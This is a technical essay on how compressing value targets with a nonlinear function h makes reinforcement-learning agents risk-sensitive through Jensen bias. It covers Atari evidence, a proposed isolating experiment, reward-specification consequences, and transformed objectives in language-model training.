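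A logarithm can make learning harder when returns are large. Fatemi and Tavakoli note that an increase from 19 to 20 is only 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, so the network has to learn a much smaller difference. Their LogLinDQN therefore replaces the logarithm with LogLin, which is linear for larger values. LogLinDQN scored much higher than both LogDQN and DQN on several games and about the same on the rest. Its mean score was competitive with that of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN.

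LogLinDQN and LogDQN differ only in the function h, so comparing them shows that the shape of h affects scores. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Jensen bias, because the straight part of LogLin both removes the bias and makes large values easier to tell apart. The results also come from only three runs of each agent.

The third agent, C2D, learns distributions, and its exact operator has no Jensen bias. Lindenberg and colleagues ran it three times per game and compared it with published results from five runs of each baseline. After 200 million frames, C2D had a higher mean score than Rainbow and IQN, another distributional agent, and about the same median as IQN. But it reached human level on fewer games than either, and its trimmed mean took more than 150 million frames to catch up with theirs.

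C2D did best in games where rewards were frequent, large and variable. In Asterix it scored about 62,700, compared with 8,500 for an average human. It was weaker where rewards were sparse and small. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 39 points, compared with a human average of about 4,750, and in Tennis it scored −23.8, no better than random play. Lindenberg and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to poor exploration, which a better value estimate cannot fix by itself.

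C2D extends C51 with movable outcomes and a different loss, network and transform. Lindenberg and colleagues leave an ablation of the transform to future work. Their results show that an agent can use compression without the Jensen bias and still score well, but not how much avoiding the bias helps.

### R2D2, MuZero and Agent57

The transform of Pohlen and colleagues spread quickly among the strongest Atari agents. R2D2, which Kapturowski presents in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, was the first agent to exceed human level on 52 of the 57 games in the larger benchmark. MuZero exceeded human level on 51. In 2020, *Agent57* reported the first agent to do so on all 57, so the score comparisons above are mostly of historical interest.

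All three agents used h, often with success, but h alone did not determine their results. In Skiing, MuZero scored −29,968, far below random play at −17,098, while Agent57 scored −4,203, slightly above the average human. *Agent57* attributes its progress to better exploration, more stable training and a discount factor that adapts to each game.

Agent57 learns separate values for the game's rewards and for its exploration bonuses. One experiment compared two ways of combining these values: either adding the stored values directly, or expanding them to their original units, adding them, and compressing the sum. The choice made no apparent difference on ten hard games. Both versions trained on compressed targets, so the experiment tests only how the agent combines its two estimates and is not an ablation of h.

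The appendix to *Agent57* also defines its multi-step update by applying h after taking the mean, which is the safe order. But the loss compresses each sampled target separately, so the network learns a mean of compressed targets. Both orders give the same result in a deterministic game with a fixed deterministic policy. Agent57 trained and played without sticky actions, which would have added randomness to the game.

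Among the more recent designs described earlier, Disco103 and *Horizon Imagination* still have the bias in their value estimates, while DreamerV3 removed it from its critic in 2024. These few examples do not show which approach is more common among leading agents, or how much the bias hurts the performance of those that still have it.

### What Atari scores can establish

The Atari results are good evidence that compressed targets can help a network learn, but much weaker evidence that the Jensen bias is harmless, because Atari games have few situations where the bias could matter.

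Sticky actions add randomness, but the consequences are usually small. Suppose an agent expects 1,000 more points and would lose 50 of them if its last action were repeated. The 25% chance of a repeat lowers the mean by 12.5 points, and under the h of Pohlen and colleagues the Jensen gap is only about 0.07 points, which could change a decision only between nearly equal actions. If a repeat would instead end the game and lose all 1,000 points, the mean is 750 but the certainty equivalent is about 632, so the agent would wrongly prefer a sure 700. How often the bias matters therefore depends on how often a single repeat is disastrous, which cannot be determined from average scores.

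Exploration can make targets random even in a deterministic game. Pohlen and colleagues trained partly on targets that sum ten steps of observed rewards, and their agents took random actions between 0.1% and 10% of the time. At the 10% rate, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the nine actions after the first is random. The resulting spread in the targets affects the compressed mean.

When a training episode ends can also change how an agent treats risk. Many Atari agents treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode, which Pohlen and colleagues say makes an agent risk-averse. Lindenberg and colleagues trained their agent this way, but Pohlen and colleagues did not. If the two groups' agents differ in caution, h may therefore not be the cause.

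Finally, a transform can raise the score without reducing the number of wrong choices caused by the Jensen bias. For example, it could prevent a hundred mistakes from approximation errors while introducing ten through the bias. The score would rise, and the ten mistakes would go unnoticed. Counting them would require knowing the best action in each state, which is rarely possible in Atari.

### An experiment that would isolate the bias

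None of these experiments measures how often the Jensen bias makes a network choose the wrong action in a highly random environment. A suitable test would use a simulator small enough for Q* to be computed exactly but large enough that the network has to share parameters between states. Its rewards would vary widely in size, so that compression could help.

For each state and action, the simulator would draw 32 independent outcomes and compute their ordinary targets U₁ to U₃₂. Two copies of the same network would then train on the same draws:

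- **Compress first:** the target is the average of h(U₁), …, h(U₃₂).
- **Average first:** the target is h applied to the average of U₁, …, U₃₂.

The first has the same mean as the usual single-sample target, so it keeps the full bias of T_h, while the second removes most of that bias. Both use the same function, network and number of samples. Comparing an agent that uses one sample with an agent that averages 32 would be less informative, because the averaging agent's targets would also be much less noisy.

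The experimenter could increase the randomness without changing any mean by replacing each reward r with a reward of r/p, given with probability p. At p = 1 nothing is random, and the two networks should perform equally well. The gap between them should grow as p falls. Suppose the choice is between a sure 4 and a gamble with mean 5, and the agents use the full h of Pohlen and colleagues without approximation errors. The compress-first agent should switch to the sure 4 once p drops below about 0.59. The average-first agent should stay with the gamble until p is about 0.03, where even 32 draws often contain no reward.

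The main result would be the share of states where each network's greedy action is wrong according to Q*, and the expected return lost through those errors. A third network, trained on raw averages of the same 32 targets, would show what compression gains. If it made more mistakes than the compress-first network, the transform's benefit would outweigh its bias in that environment. Comparing the compress-first and average-first networks would show how much of the remaining loss the bias causes.

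## Consequences for specifying rewards and objectives

A designer usually specifies a task by writing a reward function, and may leave the choice of learning rule to someone else. This works only if the reward function determines the goal by itself. With T_h it does not:

1. An agent's objective is whatever its choices would maximise if learning succeeded completely, with unlimited data and exact storage.
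2. Under the ordinary Bellman operator, those choices maximise the expected return.
3. Under T_h, with the same rewards, they maximise a certainty equivalent applied at every step.
4. In some environments the two objectives favour different actions, as Lindenberg and colleagues proved.

So two agents can have the same environment, discount factor and reward function and still have different objectives.

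The first premise is the easiest to dispute. A designer could insist that the objective is whatever they meant by the rewards, and that the T_h agent is bad at pursuing it. But an agent that is bad at maximising something should get better with training, and this one settles on a different choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that changing the discount factor also changes values and behaviour, and designers already accept that γ is part of the specification. The fourth premise fails in deterministic environments, where the rewards and γ are enough.

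### The approximation-error objection

T_h can misrank actions even without the approximation error of a neural network. With exact values stored in a table, the agent still chooses a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0, which has a mean of 5. A larger network would not correct this choice, because it would only approximate the same wrong ranking more closely.

The objection has some force in nearly deterministic games, where the Jensen gaps are small and network errors may well cause most of the wrong choices.

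### A rare disaster

Suppose an agent can pay 50 for a precaution, or skip it and face a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Skipping costs 100 on average, so the agent should pay, but it skips the precaution if it uses the h of Pohlen and colleagues.

| Option | Average loss | Stored value | Equivalent sure loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for the precaution | 50 | −6.64 | 50 |
| Skip it | 100 | −1.99 | 7.5 |

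The agent would not give up even 8 units of reward to avoid an average loss of 100. Over 100 separate episodes, it has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

An ordinary Q-learner may also skip the precaution at first, because it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tries without a disaster. After enough disasters, its estimate for skipping approaches −100 and it starts taking the precaution. The T_h agent keeps skipping it, however many disasters occur. It would take the precaution only if the chance of disaster were above 3.3%, whereas the correct threshold is 0.5%. The error arises because the loss is rare and extreme. If the same average loss came from a 50% chance of losing 200, the stored value would be −7.59 and the agent would take the precaution.

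No single larger penalty fixes the problem. To move the threshold to 0.5%, the designer would have to set the penalty for a loss of 10,000 at about 101,000. The agent would then be too cautious in other cases. For example, it would give up 500 to avoid a 3% chance of the same loss, even though the expected loss is only 300.

Whether the agent makes this mistake also depends on how many other points it expects. If 1,000 points are certain to follow either choice, with no discounting, the agent treats skipping as a sure loss of about 86 points and correctly chooses not to skip. It starts choosing correctly when it expects about 260 further points. Someone who tested the agent only where it expects a high score could miss the problem.

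### What a reward function pins down

Many reward functions describe the same task, even for an ordinary agent. Skalse and colleagues group reward functions that lead to the same Q*, or to the same optimal policies. They prove that two reward functions give the same Q* exactly when every action in every state has the same mean reward under both. A designer can therefore move reward between an action's possible next states without changing Q*, as long as the mean stays the same.

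T_h splits these groups. For example, suppose an action gives a certain reward of 5 and ends the episode. If the reward is instead 10 or 0, depending on which of two equally likely final states the agent reaches, Q* is still 5, so an ordinary agent still prefers this action to a certain reward of 4. For the T_h agent, the action is now worth only 3.71, so it switches to the certain 4.

Potential-based shaping can also change the T_h agent's choice. If the state where the agent chooses has a potential of −100, shaping adds 100 to every payoff, and the agent switches back to the gamble. Rescaling the rewards can change its choice too, as it did when a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 became a sure 0.4 and an even chance of 1.

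This also matters when a program infers the reward function from human judgments. If people only rank individual runs from best to worst, the data don't include how much better one run is than another. Suppose they rank 10 above 4 and 4 above 0. Any increasing function of these numbers fits the ranking, but whether the even chance of 10 or 0 is better than the sure 4 depends on which function is used. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that such rankings are not enough in stochastic environments.

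Comparisons between lotteries over runs determine the reward function up to positive scaling, potential shaping where the potential has the same value in every starting state, and the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach. None of these differences affects which policies are optimal for an ordinary agent. But scaling and shaping can each change what a T_h agent chooses, so even ideal preference data do not determine what it will do.

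### When a goal reduces to expected reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals the hypothesis holds for. It treats a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions.

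Their theorem has five conditions. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- The ordering compares every pair of distributions.
- It contains no cycles.
- If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two options with the same third option does not change their order. This is the independence condition from earlier.

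The fifth concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in their value by a factor γ, which can depend on the step, but may not reverse their order. If a goal meets all five conditions, there is a reward function r for which the utility u of a history satisfies

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history).

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences also satisfy additivity. Otherwise, the agent may also need a signal that multiplies later rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that encoding a goal as a reward assumes that all outcomes can be compared and traded off against one another.

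The theorem guarantees that a reward function expresses the goal only if the agent maximises its expected sum. T_h does not do this, and its own objective violates independence. To see why, take the running example h(x) = √(x+1) − 1 with no discounting, and consider three histories:

- A shows a blue light and pays 100, then pays 10.
- B shows a green light and pays 100, then pays 10.
- C shows a blue light and pays 100, then pays nothing.

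A and B are both worth 110. Now mix each equally with C. In the mixture of A and C, the light is always blue, so the agent does not learn the outcome until after the first payment. In the mixture of B and C, the colour reveals the outcome at once. As in the earlier example of a sure 100 and a coin toss, this difference in timing makes the mixtures worth 103.66 and 104.94, although independence requires them to be equally good.

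Within one environment, lowering each action's reward by its Jensen gap reproduces the objective of T_h. The required reduction changes with the probabilities, so no single reward function can reproduce that objective in every environment.

A deliberate attitude to risk can satisfy more of the conditions if the agent maximises the expected utility of the whole return, which satisfies the first four. With a square-root utility, this objective fails the fifth because the agent's choices depend on the reward it has already accumulated, but adding that reward to the state solves this.

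Bowling and colleagues propose a larger state for goals that penalise variance too. In their example, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the other value, so it has to remember the first reward. A larger state is enough there, but not for variance penalties in general, because they also violate independence. If the score is the mean minus the variance, an even chance of 2 or 0 scores 0, the same as a sure 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 2 gives scores of 0.75 and 0, although independence requires the two mixtures to rank equally. No reward function on a larger state can reproduce that ranking.

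### Transforms that are learned or tuned

If a program learns or tunes h, the agent's attitude to risk changes whenever h does.

If the program chooses h to make the values easier for a network to fit, a straight line offers no advantage. The network's last layer can absorb any rescaling or shift, so when errors are measured relative to the spread of the targets, all straight lines do equally well and only a curved h can improve the fit.

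For example, let h(x) = (x+1)^p and let the program tune p. The even chance of 10 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of 4.22 at p = 0.7 and 3.80 at p = 0.55. If p moves from 0.7 to 0.55, the agent switches from the gamble to the sure 4, although nobody has changed the rewards.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) learn a transform from data to change the objective. In their main example, a player starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of the total to stake on each coin toss. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Staking everything maximises the expected total, which grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost every player who stakes everything is eventually ruined. Maximising the expected logarithm of the total means staking only a quarter of it on each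 toss.

They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and ran each resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses. The median final total was 0.00025 without the transform and 5,645 with the logarithm. The agent trained without the transform still had the higher mean, which it was trained to maximize, because a few runs ended with enormous totals. Its mean was about 48,000 over a million runs, compared with 15,883 over 100 runs for the agent trained with the logarithm.

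When the rules of the game are unknown, Baumann and colleagues estimate how the variance v(u) of changes in the total depends on its current value u, and choose a transform h with slope 1/√v(u). A variance proportional to u² gives a logarithm, a variance proportional to u gives a square root, and a constant variance gives a straight line. The data therefore determine the agent's attitude to risk. A new policy can produce different data and so may require a different transform.

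Other methods learn more of the target. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adjusts parameters of the return, such as the discount factor, during training. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a neural network computes the whole target from a sampled run and is trained to improve the agent's later performance. The target need not be a linear function of the return. Learning the target this way is still safer than choosing h by training error, because if performance means average return, a target that leads the agent to take gambles that lower average return should do badly. This protection is weak against disasters too rare to appear in training.

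Some methods adjust the attitude to risk explicitly. *DRL-ORA* (2023) changes a distributional agent's risk level during training according to how uncertain the agent is about its environment. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies a nonlinear function to each kind of reward. The function's three parameters set a minimum satisfactory reward, the penalty for falling below it, and how quickly gains above it lose value.

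A learned transform can also be safe by design. Pop-Art, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues, learns only a scale and a shift, and when these change it adjusts the network so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises a learned shaping function for departing from the potential-based form. The penalty term ended at 0.0034, and the paper puts the largest resulting change in policy ranking at 0.001. Staying close to that form protects an agent that maximises expected reward, but a T_h agent can change its choice even when the shaping is exactly potential-based.

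### Monotone transforms of success probability

Some methods for training language models also maximise a transformed quantity, but they apply the transform to a probability. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider a model that answers questions while a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly. They show that several popular methods approximately maximise

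E[ h(p(x)) ],

where the mean is over prompts and h is an increasing function that depends on the method:

- REINFORCE, a classic algorithm, has h(t) = t.
- Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers, has h close to log t.
- GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, has h close to arcsin √t, up to a constant factor.

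With a single prompt, h does not change which policy is optimal, because whatever maximises p also maximises h(p). Here p is already an average over random answers when h is applied, so this is like transforming an action-value after it has been computed.

With several prompts, the objective applies h to each prompt separately and then averages the results. Prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps one can hurt another, and the slope of h determines how much each change counts. The table gives these slopes in the limit of many sampled answers, using h(t) = 2 arcsin √t for GRPO.

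| Current success probability | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Suppose an update raises one prompt's success probability from 0.9 to 0.92 and lowers another's from 0.1 to 0.09. This is an improvement under the REINFORCE and GRPO objectives but not under the logarithmic one. GRPO can also favour a lower average success probability. Its objective ranks probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, which average 0.52, above 0.54 on both prompts.

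The slope also depends on M, the number of answers sampled per prompt. Davis and Recht's formula for rejection sampling gives a slope of (1 − (1−t)^M)/t. For a prompt with a success rate of t = 1%, the slope is 7.7 with eight answers and approaches 100 as M grows.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any h to the identity. They point out that h makes no difference to the final result if the model is expressive enough and training finds the best solution, because answering every prompt correctly maximises every version of the objective. The approximation-error objection is therefore right in this case, because the conflict comes from limited capacity or incomplete training. It doesn't apply to T_h, where the wrong choice remains even with an exact table of action-values.

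*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the logarithm by analogy with supervised learning. Davis and Recht caution that the logarithm corresponds to maximum likelihood only when a prompt has a single correct answer. The 2026 paper assumes that each prompt has only one, although many chains of reasoning can lead to it.

The same conflict arises when one network learns several tasks. An increasing transform h of one task's loss leaves the best solution for that task unchanged but can change the compromise between tasks. The transform multiplies the task's gradient by the slope of h, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025) address this in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*. In the simplest version of their method, they scale every gradient to the same length before adding them, which removes the effect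 of the slope. They report that the method did far better than existing ones on a multi-task reinforcement-learning benchmark with badly scaled losses. This scaling would not repair T_h, because the error there arises within the average for a single action.

### Stating and testing the attitude to risk

A designer should state, along with the reward function, whether the agent is meant to be sensitive to risk. If the agent is meant only to maximise expected return, the programmer can still compress the values, but in a random environment the agent should average outcomes in their original units before compressing the average.

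The transformation h is a poor way to make an agent cautious, because anyone who later adjusts h to improve training would also change how cautious the agent is. It is better to choose a utility function W, maximise E[W(return)], and include the accumulated reward and remaining time in the state.

Peng and colleagues distinguish this objective from W(E[return]), which applies W after taking the mean. With one kind of reward and an increasing W, maximizing W(E[return]) makes the agent no more cautious, because W preserves the order of the mean returns. With several kinds of reward, the two objectives can differ greatly. Suppose W is the product of two rewards, and a policy earns one or the other in each episode but never both. The product of the mean rewards can be high, even though the product is zero in every episode.

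To check the result, the designer can offer the trained agent choices between a sure payoff and a random payoff with a known mean, raising the sure payoff in small steps until the agent switches to it. The switching point is the agent's certainty equivalent, which equals the mean if the agent is risk-neutral. The table shows where an exact T_h agent with Pohlen and colleagues' h would switch.

| Random payoff | Mean | T_h agent switches at |
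| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 3.71 |
| Even chance of −10 or 0 | −5 | −3.71 |
| 1% chance of −10,000, otherwise 0 | −100 | −7.5 |
| The same, with a certain 1,000 to follow either choice | −100 | −86 |

The agent must learn these payoffs for the test to be meaningful, so the choices should be part of its training environment. It needs thousands of forced tries of the 1% gamble. The designer should also include control choices that replace the random payoff with its mean. If the agent switches at the wrong point in the controls too, the cause is probably approximation error. If it switches at the wrong point only when the payoff is random, the cause is probably how it handles risk.

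A second check is to multiply every reward by ten and retrain the agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that a positive linear change to expected returns preserves the preference between any two distributions of runs, so a risk-neutral agent should make the same choices as before, apart from training noise. A T_h agent may choose differently because its choices depend on the units of the reward.
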